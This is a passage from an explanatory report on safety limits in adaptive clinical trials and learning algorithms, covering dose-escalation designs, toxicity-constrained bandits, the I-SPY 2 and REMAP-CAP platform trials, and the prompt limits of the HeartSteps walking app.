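A committee of clinicians and researchers reviews each proposed dose and can choose another. Its members see information that the model lacks, such as less severe side effects. Statisticians can also show them in advance which dose the model would select after every possible combination of results in the next few groups.

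Human judgment can also make a trial less cautious. A trial of rViscumin in solid tumours had a 20% target and a ban on skipping doses. The 11th patient had severe weakness at 4,000 ng/kg, which was counted as a dose-limiting toxicity. After the 26th patient had one at 4,800 ng/kg, the safety committee reviewed the records and decided not to count the earlier event because it had resolved within a day. The estimated risk at 5,600 ng/kg was then 21%, and the next patient received that dose, even though the previous patient had had a toxicity at a lower one. The trial ended after 37 patients with three confirmed toxicities and selected 5,600 ng/kg, with an estimated risk of 16% and a confidence interval from 6% to 44%. The committee may well have been right about the 11th patient, but it changed what counted as harm during the trial, and every calculated limit depends on that judgment.

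### How many patients each design overdoses

The best evidence from completed trials is a review of 84 trials of targeted cancer drugs, *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*. On average, nine patients per trial received more than the maximum tolerated dose under the 3+3 rule, compared with ten under accelerated titration, which raises the dose quickly at first, and four under modified versions of continual reassessment. The number treated below the maximum tolerated dose was similar in all three groups, between 19 and 23.

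However, only six of the 84 trials used continual reassessment, and nobody assigned designs to drugs at random. Teams that chose the newer method may have had more statistical help or drugs that were easier to dose. Simulations avoid this problem by testing every design on the same imaginary drug. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* summarizes several simulations in which model-based designs overdosed fewer patients than other designs did and gave fewer patients doses too low to help.

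Continual reassessment does not always outperform the 3+3 rule. Samantha Hinsley of Cancer Research UK simulated trials with only three doses and at most 18 patients, in an abstract published in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 46% of the time on average, and continual reassessment found it 36% to 49% of the time, depending on the initial guesses and the group size. With so few doses and patients, the initial guesses strongly affect the result. They mattered less when James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, reanalysed data from a real trial of the drug AZD3514. Continual reassessment led to the same final dose with six different sets of guesses, and so did the 3+3 rule.

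The evidence favours model-based designs when there are many doses to explore, provided the trial also has the simple limits described above. Adoption has still been slow. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review of trials from 2020 to 2022, found that 74% used the 3+3 rule, down from 88% in an earlier review. Wheeler and colleagues list doctors' fear that they cannot override a model's recommendation as one obstacle, but the leukaemia trial shows that this fear is unfounded.

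### Bandits with a toxicity constraint

The methods so far learn only about harm. A bandit algorithm could also learn which dose works and try to give it to as many patients as possible. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019) points out that this brings back the trade-off between treating current patients well and recommending the right dose at the end. An ordinary bandit algorithm also does nothing to avoid a toxic dose that shrinks tumours.

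Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, proposed an algorithm called SEEDA that separates the two questions. It first uses a toxicity curve to decide which doses are admissible. Among those, it chooses the dose with the highest plausible effectiveness, adding a bonus for doses that few patients have tried. Formally, it aims to maximize the expected number of patients who benefit, subject to

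P(average toxicity over the trial ≤ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where *θ* is the toxicity limit and *δ* is a small probability of failure.

This constraint limits the average toxicity rate across the whole trial. If *θ* is 0.35, a trial could give half of its patients a dose with a 5% toxicity rate and the other half a dose with a 60% rate, because the average is 32.5%. Shen and colleagues also prove that the expected number of patients on unsafe doses stays below a constant, however long the trial runs. The trial therefore can't keep experimenting with toxic doses indefinitely, but this bound protects later patients much more than early ones.

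SEEDA puts early patients at particular risk of overdose in two ways. It first tries every dose once, in ascending order, regardless of how patients respond. After that, it excludes a dose only when even an optimistic estimate of its toxicity is above the limit, so it still allows doses whose safety is uncertain. Overdose control instead excludes a dose until there is enough evidence that it is safe, which is much easier to defend in a first trial in people.

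Shen and colleagues simulated a drug with six doses, two of which had toxicity rates above the 35% limit. SEEDA gave those two doses to 17% of patients, compared with 23% under the 3+3 rule, 46% under Thompson sampling without a toxicity constraint and 63% under continual reassessment. Continual reassessment's figure is so high partly because the method seeks the toxicity rate closest to 35%, and in this example a dose with a 45% rate is closer than the best safe dose, which has a rate of 20%. The simulated trials had 900 patients, whereas the leukaemia trial had 18.

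SEEDA's published tests are all simulations. Two of them used real datasets, but only for the drugs' effectiveness, and the toxicities were invented. The most common designs in the 2020 to 2022 review were the 3+3 rule, continual reassessment and the Bayesian optimal interval design, none of which is a bandit with a toxicity constraint. Such algorithms had no established place in cancer trials, though a hospital may have tried one on a small scale.

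### From the highest tolerable dose to the best one

Looking for the highest tolerable dose made sense for chemotherapy, where higher doses usually had more effect and patients had few alternatives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now discourages relying on this approach for newer drugs. The FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) explains that drugs aimed at a specific molecular pathway often work about as well below the maximum tolerated dose, with fewer side effects. Some never reach a maximum, and 48% of dose-escalation trials in the 2020 to 2022 review ended without finding one.

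Patients may take a targeted drug for months or years, and persistent mild diarrhoea can make them stop taking a drug that was helping. A count of severe toxicities in the first weeks does not include this, so a trial can satisfy every limit on overdosing and still end with a dose that is too high.

The FDA therefore recommends comparing several doses before approval, preferably by randomizing patients among them. Random assignment is acceptable at this stage because the escalation trial has already identified doses that patients can tolerate. The trial may be adaptive, allowing investigators to close a dose group after an interim analysis of benefit or harm. Sponsors should specify in advance which rates of toxicity would lead them to pause the trial, close a group or stop altogether. The guidance isn't binding, but the agency can put a trial on hold if the chosen dose exposes patients to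 unreasonable risk.

In November 2026, the FDA addressed the escalation stage itself in a draft, *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors* (2026), which is also non-binding and is open for comment until January 11, 2027. As The Priority Review's *FDA draft guidance sets out how early-phase solid tumor protocols should handle* (2026) reports, the draft accepts both rule-based and model-based escalation as long as the protocol specifies the design in advance. It recommends that investigators watch for dose-limiting toxicities for at least one full treatment cycle. It also recommends that trials starting with one patient per dose generally switch to groups of at least three after any side effect of grade 2 (moderate) or worse, whether or not the drug seems to have caused it. This rule responds to much milder harm than a dose-limiting toxicity and needs no model. The draft does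 not cover blood cancers, so it would not apply to a leukaemia trial like the one of ssHHT.

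## I-SPY 2 and REMAP-CAP: shifting patients towards better treatments

Once researchers have chosen a dose, they still have to find out whether the drug works better than existing treatment, and in which patients. A conventional trial tests one drug and then closes. A platform trial tests many treatments under one master protocol and can run for years, adding and dropping treatments as results come in. The treatments usually share a control group. Five separate trials with 100 patients per group would need 1,000 patients, half of them on control, while a platform trial could test the same five drugs with 600.

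Platform trials suit response-adaptive randomization because when one drug does badly, there is usually another promising one to offer. Two of the best known are I-SPY 2, in breast cancer, and REMAP-CAP, in severe pneumonia. Robertson and colleagues credit I-SPY 2 and another cancer trial, BATTLE, with showing investigators that the method was workable, after the ECMO trials had discouraged many of them.

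### Eight types of tumour and one early outcome

I-SPY 2 ran from 2010 to 2022 and tested drugs that patients with high-risk stage II or III breast cancer took before surgery. It was designed by Donald Berry, who had defended the evidence from the Michigan ECMO trial. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025), Berry explains that the investigators used three tests to sort the tumours into eight subtypes. One test detects hormone receptors, another detects a receptor called HER2, and the third, MammaPrint, is based on 70 genes. The investigators evaluated each drug in up to ten signatures, which are combinations of subtypes that a drug might be approved for, such as all HER2-positive tumours.

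An algorithm can't learn much from an outcome that takes years to appear. I-SPY 2 therefore used pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. Even this took more than five months, so the model also used MRI scans from weeks 3 and 12 to estimate how patients still in treatment would respond, as *Multi-platform biomarkers of response to an immune checkpoint inhibitor* describes.

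*Safety and efficacy of HSP90 inhibitor ganetespib for neoadjuvant treatment* (Lang, Forero-Torres and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among patients with follow-up data, only one of the 51 who had a complete response later had a relapse or similar event, compared with 45 of the 168 others. This early outcome is therefore a good guide to a patient's prospects, but that doesn't prove that a drug which produces more complete responses will also prevent more relapses.

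### How the model set the odds

Each month, the statisticians updated the estimated response rates for every drug and subtype, along with the assignment probabilities. Within a subtype, 20% of patients went to the control group, and the model divided the rest among the experimental drugs, favouring those more likely to be better than control. If only one experimental drug was open to that subtype, patients were split evenly between it and control.

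Suppose three drugs are available for one subtype, and their probabilities of beating control are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the drugs' shares are proportional to these probabilities, the next patient has a 20% chance of receiving control and a 40%, 27% and 13% chance of receiving the three drugs, respectively. For another subtype, the order might be reversed. A fifth of patients kept receiving standard treatment however good the alternatives looked. This fixed share is a safety constraint in the strict sense, although it mainly protects the comparison with control.

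In I-SPY 2, only tumour response influenced a patient's odds of being assigned each treatment, so the people running the trial had to watch for side effects themselves. Among patients given ganetespib, one of the drugs tested, 81% had diarrhoea, compared with 42% of the control group, and 40% stopped treatment early, compared with 24% of the control group.

Berry also helped to design a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, in which the algorithm's reward accounted for harm. Every two weeks, the algorithm shifted patients among seven doses according to an index that combined blood sugar, weight, heart rate and blood pressure. The monitoring board could overrule the algorithm only for safety reasons.

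### Graduating at 85%

A drug "graduated" from I-SPY 2 when, in at least one signature, the model gave it at least an 85% chance of beating control in a hypothetical 300-patient phase 3 trial. *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer* specifies that half of those 300 patients would receive control treatment. Enrolment also ended if the drug reached its maximum number of patients or, according to *Adaptive Randomization of Neratinib in Early Breast Cancer*, if its chance of beating control fell below 10% in every signature.

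This chance is called a predictive probability. The model calculates how often the future trial would succeed at each response rate consistent with the data, then averages the results.

| Drug | Signature | Response, drug | Response, control | Final predictive probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neratinib | HER2-positive, hormone-receptor-negative | 56% | 33% | 79% | graduated |
| Veliparib with carboplatin | triple-negative | 51% | 26% | 88% | graduated |
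| Ganetespib | triple-negative | 38% | 22% | 72% | did not graduate |

If the estimated rates for neratinib and the control were exactly right, a 300-patient trial would succeed about 98% of the time. But the 2016 neratinib paper reports a plausible range of 11% to 54% for the control rate, and this uncertainty lowers the average chance of success to 79%.

That is below the 85% threshold. Neratinib passed it while patients were still enrolling, then fell back once all the results were in. This often happens when a trial checks its results repeatedly. A drug whose true benefit is close to the threshold will probably cross it at some point by chance, so its results at graduation tend to overstate its benefit.

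Nine of the 23 experimental treatments graduated, and Berry reports that four of them have since received marketing approval for some form of early breast cancer. Veliparib graduated in combination with carboplatin, but a phase 3 trial then tested carboplatin with and without it. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* gives the response rates as 53% with veliparib and 58% without. Adaptive assignment could not have shown whether veliparib added any benefit to carboplatin, because every patient in that group of I-SPY 2 received both drugs.

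### A second chance for patients who respond poorly

Berry did not support the trial that replaced I-SPY 2. The new trial limits the harm of a bad assignment in another way, by changing the treatment of patients who do not respond well. Norwood, Yau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* that patients start on an experimental drug for about 12 weeks, with an MRI scan every three to six weeks. Those who respond well can go straight to surgery and avoid further treatment. The others are randomly assigned again, this time to one of the best established treatments for their subtype, and those who still do not respond receive rescue chemotherapy.

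The algorithm therefore has to compare whole sequences, since a drug that works well at first may weaken the one that follows. It calculates the probability that each first drug belongs to the best sequence, then moves the randomization odds closer to equal with the same power formula as Thall and Wathen's rule. In the team's simulations, more patients had a complete response than under equal randomization, and the trial identified the best sequence at least about as often. The rescue step protects each patient more strongly than any adjustment of the odds, because it works even if the algorithm is wrong.

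### REMAP-CAP in the pandemic

Researchers conceived REMAP-CAP after the 2009 influenza pandemic, partly to have a trial ready for the next one. It enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 9 March 2020, two days before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and has randomized more than 24,000 patients since then. The trial sorts competing treatments into domains, such as antivirals or drugs that calm the immune system, and a patient can take part in several. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that nearly half of the patients have done so.

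Derde, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, report on the immune domain, which ran in 133 hospitals in nine countries. It compared four drugs with no immune treatment. Several limits applied whatever the data indicated:

- Each hospital chose in advance at least two options that it could offer, and at first one of them had to be no treatment.
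- Patients with a very low platelet count could not receive tocilizumab or sarilumab.
- Patients on corticosteroids could not receive interferon, because earlier research had suggested that the combination might be harmful.

Most patients in the domain were taking corticosteroids, so under the last rule only 21 patients received interferon, too few for the trial to assess it.

The statisticians analysed the results at regular intervals. Each analysis could change the assignment probabilities, or end a comparison if the results met preset thresholds for superiority, inferiority, equivalence or futility. The trial had no maximum size. Doctors knew which drug each of their patients received, but neither they nor the steering committee saw the assignment probabilities or the pooled results. The trial also had a data monitoring board.

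On 19 November 2020, tocilizumab met the threshold for superiority and the investigators closed the no-treatment group. They ended the remaining comparisons in April 2021, when tocilizumab and sarilumab appeared equivalent and anakinra inferior.

| Treatment | Patients assigned | Died in hospital | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | Probability of being better than no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
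| Tocilizumab | 972 | 33.6% | 1.46 (1.13 to 1.87) | 99.8% |
| Sarilumab | 485 | 32.7% | 1.50 (1.13 to 2.00) | 99.8% |
| Anakinra | 378 | 39.7% | 0.99 (0.74 to 1.35) | 46.6% |
| No immune treatment | 418 | 36.9% | – | – |

The odds ratio is based on a scale that ranks death as the worst outcome and otherwise counts days without organ support, up to day 21. A ratio above 1 means patients did better.

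The evidence that the two drugs were equivalent weakened after the trial had acted on it, as the evidence for neratinib had. Equivalence required more than a 90% probability that the odds ratio between the drugs lay between 1/1.2 and 1.2. The April analysis met this requirement, but the probability fell to 84.9% in the complete data, because sarilumab then looked slightly better. The investigators still advise doctors to treat the drugs as equally effective, which seems reasonable when either may be in short supply.

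Closing the no-treatment group only partly protected later patients from an inferior option. Investigators continued to randomize patients to anakinra for almost five months, and it turned out to be no better than no treatment.

### Lost power with two treatments

Statisticians still disagree about whether such trials should adapt their randomization odds at all. Robertson and colleagues quote Thall, who helped devise the softened rule, as telling researchers in 2020 to "Just Say No" to the method in comparative trials. In *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2020), Proschan and Evans write that the method's problems "more than offset any potential benefits".

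The oldest objection is that a trial comparing two treatments usually has less power when its groups are unequal, because it estimates the difference less precisely. The table starts from a trial that has 80% power with 200 patients split evenly, and assumes that outcomes vary equally in both groups.

| Share on the better treatment | Power with 200 patients | Patients needed for 80% power | Of these, on the worse treatment |
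|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 200 | 100 |
| 67% | 75% | 225 | 75 |
| 80% | 61% | 313 | 63 |
| 90% | 39% | 556 | 56 |

Compared with an even split, assigning 80% of patients to the better treatment means 37 fewer people receive the worse one, but the trial needs 113 more participants to keep the same power, and everyone outside it waits longer for the answer. At least 50 patients must receive the worse treatment to keep that power, however uneven the split. These figures assume the split is fixed from the start. A trial that moves gradually from 50% to 80% needs fewer extra participants.

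Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, reply that an even split gives the most power only when outcomes vary equally in both groups, which is rare. This is true, but the correction is often small. With success rates of 25% and 35%, the most powerful split puts 52% of patients on the better treatment. With rates of 70% and 90%, it puts 60% on the worse one, because its results vary more. An algorithm that maximizes power may therefore be worse for the patients in the trial.

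The case for shifting patients is stronger in trials with many treatments, because patients diverted from a failing group can strengthen the comparison that matters. In Meurer's simulations, shifting patients helped when one of the three treatments was clearly best, but not when two were equally good.

The phase 2 trial of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, compared five dose regimens with placebo in at most 856 patients. It kept the share of patients on placebo equal to the share on the leading dose, and ended with 247 on placebo and 253 on that dose. If the starting proportions had continued, these groups would have had about 245 and 122 patients, and the variance of the comparison would have been about 50% higher. Besides adaptation, a regulator's decision changed who received the highest dose. Partway through the trial, the regulator, from outside the United States, barred that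 dose for carriers of the APOE4 gene variant. Many carriers already taking it had to stop, which left large gaps in the data.

Berry objects to making power the main goal because he considers the patients in a trial as important as later ones. He calculates that if every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each of two treatments, the best possible strategy cures an average of 64.9% of patients in a 100-patient trial. Equal randomization cures 50%, and knowing the better treatment from the start would cure 66.7%. But under that assumption the two treatments' success rates differ by 33 percentage points on average, far more than those of most rival drugs, and the gain over equal randomization shrinks as the difference gets smaller.

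Supporters and critics of response-adaptive randomization disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *A Discussion with Michael Proschan on Response-Adaptive Randomization*, Scott Berry (2025) debated the method with Proschan, one of its best-known critics. Although Berry led the design of REMAP-CAP, the summary of the debate lists lower efficiency in two-treatment trials as a potential problem, and lists better efficiency as a potential benefit only for trials with several treatments.

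### When the patients change during the trial

A second problem arises when patients who enrol later are healthier or sicker than earlier ones, or receive better general care. If the odds of being assigned to each treatment shift during the trial, this time trend can make two identical treatments look different, whereas with constant odds it affects all groups alike.

Suppose treatments A and B both succeed 40% of the time in the first half of a trial and 60% of the time in the second half, when patients have milder cases. The algorithm splits the first 200 patients evenly, but early successes happen to favor A, so it assigns A to 80% of the next 200. The table uses each treatment's expected number of successes to isolate the effect of the trend.

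| Period | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0 |
| Next 200 patients | 96 of 160 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 0 |
| All 400 patients | 136 of 260 (52.3%) | 64 of 140 (45.7%) | 6.6 points |

A appears better only because more of its patients arrived in the easier period. If later patients had been sicker instead, with the two success rates reversed, A would have appeared 6.6 points worse. A larger trial does not help, because with ten times as many patients the gap would stay the same and a standard test would show overwhelming evidence of a difference.

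Stratifying by period removes the effect of the trend. It compares the treatments within each period and then averages the differences, which gives zero here. It does not remove the effect of the lucky run. It also loses some precision, and in this example it provides about 18% less information than an even split throughout would have.

In REMAP-CAP's COVID-19 data, 67% of patients in the no-treatment group were taking corticosteroids when they enrolled, compared with 82% to 89% in the three main drug groups, probably because many patients in the no-treatment group enrolled before steroids became routine. Derde and colleagues adjusted for each two-week period of the pandemic and advise caution with unadjusted figures, including the death rates in the table above.

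Stratifying works directly only if every period includes patients on both treatments. A minimum assignment probability makes this likely, so probability clipping serves a statistical purpose as well as a protective one. After November 2020, REMAP-CAP had no patients without immune treatment, so its model had to estimate how untreated patients would have fared from changes in the other groups' results. I-SPY 2 used a similar method, which Berry calls a "time machine", to adjust earlier control patients' results for trends before comparing them with those of patients on newer drugs. Both methods assume that changes over time affect all the treatments in the same way. If a new virus variant made tocilizumab less effective but did not change outcomes for untreated patients, the adjustment would be wrong.

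### What doctors can infer from the odds

If doctors learn that the odds of assignment have moved towards one drug, they can guess that it is doing better. They might then delay enrolling a patient until the odds improve further, or enrol only patients they think can risk getting a different treatment. The groups would no longer be comparable, even though a computer still assigns the treatments.

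Blinding, which hides the treatment from patients and staff, prevents most of this, but nine of the 11 platform trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed did not use it. REMAP-CAP relied on keeping the probabilities secret, and I-SPY 2 also waited until a drug's last patient had undergone surgery before revealing that the drug had stopped enrolling. Another trial, SAFER, updated its odds automatically every 24 hours for three months. Automating the updates reduces the number of people who need to see the results.

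Even when the assignment probabilities are secret, a doctor who tallies which treatments patients receive could make a fairly good guess at which one the algorithm favours. The immune domain of REMAP-CAP enrolled an average of 17 patients per hospital. If a hospital with 17 patients in the trial offered two drugs and the algorithm assigned one of them 80% of the time, there would be an 89% chance that at least 12 patients received that drug, compared with 7% if the odds were even. More treatments, smaller shifts and frequent updates all make guessing harder.

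### Moving towards the worse treatment

Early results can also shift patients towards a worse treatment, as the simulations of unrestricted Thompson sampling showed. Trials usually guard against this with a burn-in. Of the 65 trials Wilson and colleagues examined, 57 had one, typically covering about the first fifth of the planned patients.

In a 200-patient trial, that means 20 patients on each treatment. If the true success rates are 25% and 35%, the worse treatment will be ahead after the burn-in about 19% of the time and tied another 11% of the time. Extending the burn-in to 50 patients on each treatment lowers the chance that the worse one is ahead to about 11%, but uses up half the trial and leaves less to gain from adapting. Softened odds and ceilings are therefore still necessary after a burn-in.

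In *Is Response-Adaptive Randomization a "Good Thing" or Not in Clinical Trials?*, Giovagnoli considers the arguments so far inconclusive and some of the simulations unconvincing. Simulations alone probably can't settle the question, since each side can choose how many treatments to simulate and how much they differ.

### What 65 trials have documented

Wilson and colleagues looked for every trial beyond phase I that had planned to use response-adaptive randomization by October 2023. They found 65, the earliest of which was the Michigan ECMO trial. Their search was thorough but incomplete. It found no trials between 1985 and 2003, although the fluoxetine trial mentioned earlier used the method in 1994. American teams led 63% of the trials, and a quarter were in cancer.

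About half of the trials limited the odds of assignment to a treatment in some way, most often by fixing the control group's share. Only eight set a minimum or maximum share for each treatment. Four fed safety data into the algorithm, so in nearly all the others protection from side effects depended on people or on separate rules. Three quarters did not clearly describe how they kept interim results confidential.

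The review reports two kinds of benefit. The 36 trials outside platforms enrolled on average 21.5% fewer patients than the planned maximum or expected number. One of these trials enrolled 92% fewer because it studied a rare condition and stopped after four patients. Without it, the average is about 19.5%. More importantly, most of the trials also had rules for stopping early, which can reduce the number of patients even if the odds of being assigned to each treatment stay the same.

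The other benefit, which motivates the method, is that more patients receive the better treatment. Of 64 sets of results, 14 showed more patients on the most effective treatment than on the least effective, and none showed the reverse. Three were unclear, and for 47 the question did not apply, often because no treatment worked or the trial stopped early. This measure relies on each trial's own findings about which treatment was better, so a trial whose early results were misleading by chance could count as a success.

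Only eight of the 64 sets of results, all from platform trials, came from an analysis that adjusted for time trends. Only 14 reported how the odds of being assigned to each treatment had changed over time, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a trend could have distorted the rest.

Berry offers a more direct estimate of what patients gained. In I-SPY 2, 37% of patients on neratinib had a complete response, compared with 20% on control. He estimates that the neratinib figure would have been 27% if the trial had assigned the drug evenly across subtypes, and credits the extra ten percentage points to adaptive randomization. This overstates the benefit, because the algorithm assigned neratinib more often to patients with HER2-positive, hormone-receptor-negative tumours, which also responded unusually well to control treatment, at 33%. Part of the ten points therefore comes from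 giving neratinib to patients who would have done better than average without it.

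## The HeartSteps walking app: limits on when and how often to prompt

The trials described so far assign each patient one treatment, or at most a few in sequence. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, decides hundreds of times whether to prompt the same person. A single unwanted prompt does little harm unless it arrives at a dangerous moment, but many prompts become a burden. The designers therefore had to limit when and how often the app sends prompts.

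The first version, HeartSteps V1, did not learn. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) describes a six-week micro-randomized trial with 44 adults, in which the app decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to send a suggestion. Some suggestions encouraged a walk and others a break from sitting. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, the designers initially set the odds to give each person an average of two suggestions a day. *MRT-SS Calculator* (2016) explains that the app sent nothing if its sensors indicated that the person was probably walking or driving. The walking suggestions significantly increased the number of steps people took in the next 30 minutes. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the suggestions to break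 up sitting had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

HeartSteps V2 added an algorithm that learned when to send walking suggestions. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that both V2 and V3 enrolled people newly diagnosed with stage 1 hypertension (an upper blood pressure reading of 130 to 139 or a lower one of 80 to 89). Each person took part for 90 days in V2 and 270 days in V3. A copy of the trial registration on Syfrah shows that the researchers excluded people with a recent acute cardiovascular event or a condition that made exercise inadvisable, and required everyone to be able to walk for ten minutes without pain. These entry rules did much to make walking prompts safe before the algorithm made any decisions.

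### Estimating the benefit of a prompt

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the V2 algorithm, which decides five times a day, at times the participant has chosen, whether to send a walking suggestion. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. On this scale, going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one long walk can't dominate the estimates.

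The algorithm first applies the availability rule. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explains that a participant is unavailable when sending nothing is the only ethical or feasible choice, for example when the phone's sensors suggest that the person is driving. No estimate of benefit can override the rule, so it is a safety constraint in the strict sense. However, it relies on the sensors, so a driver whose phone fails to detect the car could still receive a prompt.

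If the person is available, the algorithm estimates how much a prompt would help. It uses this model of the reward *R*:

*R* = *g*(*S*)ᵀ*α*₀ + *π* *f*(*S*)ᵀ*α*₁ + (*A* − *π*) *f*(*S*)ᵀ*β* + *ε*

Here *S* is the context, *A* is 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, *π* is the probability that it sends one, and *ε* is random noise. The first two terms are the baseline, which covers everything about the person's walking that doesn't depend on whether this prompt arrives. The baseline uses information such as the temperature and the number of steps in the previous 30 minutes. The benefit of a prompt, *f*(*S*)ᵀ*β*, can vary with the person's location, how much they have used the app, how variable their recent activity has been and how many prompts they have received lately.

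Subtracting *π* from *A*, known as action centring, lets the algorithm estimate the benefit correctly even if its baseline is wrong. Suppose a person takes 1,000 steps during the morning commute and 200 in the evening, with or without a prompt, but the model uses the same baseline for both times. If the algorithm sends prompts on 80% of mornings and 20% of evenings, the prompted half-hours average 840 steps and the others 360. A simple comparison would therefore overestimate the prompts' effect by 480 steps.

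With centring, each prompted morning has a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and each unprompted morning a weight of −0.8. Prompted mornings are four times as common, so the weights cancel. The same happens in the evenings, so the estimated effect is zero on average, as it should be.

This method works because the probability of sending each prompt is known exactly. The method does not correct mistakes in the model of the benefit. The V2 model allowed temperature to affect the baseline but not the benefit, so if prompts worked less well in cold weather, the algorithm could not learn that directly.

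### A penalty for recent prompts

To keep track of how many prompts a person has received, the algorithm uses a number called the dosage. At each decision time, it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent a prompt since the last decision:

*X*(*t* + 1) = 0.95 *X*(*t*) + 1 after a prompt, and 0.95 *X*(*t*) otherwise.

If the dosage starts at 0, five prompts in a row raise it to 1, 1.95, 2.85, 3.71 and then 4.52. After a day without prompts it falls to 3.50, and after a week to 0.75. It can never exceed 20, because at that level the 5% reduction cancels out the added 1. A week of prompts at all 35 decision times would raise it from 0 to 16.7. Messages about sitting too long also count towards the dosage, since they interrupt the same person.

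The dosage affects the decision in two ways. It is part of the estimated benefit, so the algorithm can learn that prompts work less well after a few days with many prompts. It also determines a threshold, *η*, which represents how much a prompt now is expected to weaken the person's later responses. Ordinary Thompson sampling sends a prompt with the probability that its benefit is greater than zero, while HeartSteps uses the probability that the benefit is greater than *η*.

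This penalty protects participants, but it is not strictly a safety constraint, because the algorithm recalculates it from a model every night. A large enough estimated benefit will outweigh any penalty.

### The floor and the ceiling

The algorithm then clips the probability of sending a prompt, which Liao and colleagues limit to between 0.1 and 0.8. With five decisions a day, someone who is always available would receive between 0.5 and 4 prompts a day on average. The version Ghosh and colleagues describe has a higher floor of 0.2, or an average of one prompt a day. It also uses a different formula to set the chance of sending a prompt. If *p* is the probability that the benefit exceeds the threshold, that chance stays at 0.2 until *p* passes 0.5, then rises linearly to 0.8 at *p* = 0.875.

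The table shows how the penalty and the clipping work together when the algorithm's best estimate of the benefit is 0.2 on the logarithmic scale (about 22% more steps), with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Threshold *η* | Probability that the benefit exceeds it | Chance of sending a prompt | Average prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

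This conversion leads to fewer prompts than ordinary Thompson sampling when *p* is above 0.2, and more when *p* is below 0.2, which means that, by the algorithm's estimate, a prompt is unlikely to be worth sending.

Liao and colleagues say they clip *π*, the probability of sending a prompt, to support learning and later analysis. The amount of information a decision gives about the benefit of prompts is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*). A decision made with a 10% chance of sending a prompt gives 36% as much information as a coin flip, and one made with a 1% chance gives about 4%. If the chance reached zero, the algorithm could never detect that the person had started to respond to prompts.

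Clipping also helps researchers estimate, after the trial, how a different rule would have performed. One common method weights each decision by one divided by its probability. A prompt sent with probability 0.01 then counts 100 times, and a handful of such prompts can determine the result. With a floor of 0.1, no prompt counts more than ten times.

The ceiling also protects participants by limiting the average number of prompts, but the floor guarantees prompts to people who may not want or need them.

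Each night, the algorithm updates its estimates for each person separately. Its initial estimates are based on V1. For the first week, the algorithm only learns, and the app sends prompts at a fixed probability of 0.25. Sensor readings sometimes arrived late, and the system then ran the nightly update with estimated values in their place.

### When exploration works against the participant

After the first week, V2 had 83 days left, or 415 decisions. With a floor of 0.2, someone who gains nothing from the prompts would still receive about 83 of them in that time, if always available. In V3 the number would be about 260. A floor of 0.1 would halve both figures.

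In the V2 pilot study, the suggestions did not seem to make one participant walk more, but the algorithm kept sending them with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4, or one to two a day for someone who was always available. For another participant, the penalty for recent prompts took effect late.

Some of these prompts may still help the person who receives them, because a participant who ignores suggestions in a busy month may respond later. This argument weakens the longer the person goes without responding. A floor that fell to 0.05 after several weeks without signs of benefit would still allow almost two prompts a week. Each decision would then give about 19% as much information as a coin flip, compared with 64% at a floor of 0.2. That seems reasonable for someone who has already provided weeks of data, although it would make later analysis harder.

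Because of the ceiling on the probability of prompting, someone who always benefits from a prompt goes without one at one decision in five, but can still decide to take a walk. A fixed share of exploration is therefore much easier to accept in a walking app than in a drug trial, where a patient assigned to the worse treatment usually has no such alternative.

### What happened in the trials

In the pilot with eight participants, step counts rose by an average of 125. There was no control group, so the increase could have come from the season, the activity tracker or participants' initial enthusiasm. The published evaluations of V2 and V3 examine how the algorithms behaved but do not estimate how many extra steps the learned walking suggestions produced.

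Meng and colleagues evaluated the part of the app that sends messages about sitting too long. This part did not try to learn which messages worked. Its algorithm had to stay within a budget averaging 1.5 messages a day, which the researchers chose to limit the burden on participants, and to spread the messages evenly over the times when people were sitting. Every five minutes during a 12-hour day, the app checked whether the person had taken fewer than 150 steps in the past 40 minutes. Even then, it sent nothing if any of these conditions applied:

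- The person had taken more than 2,000 steps in the past two hours.
- The app had sent any kind of notification in the past hour.
- The server had received no data from the person's watch for 40 minutes.
- The person had asked the app not to disturb them.

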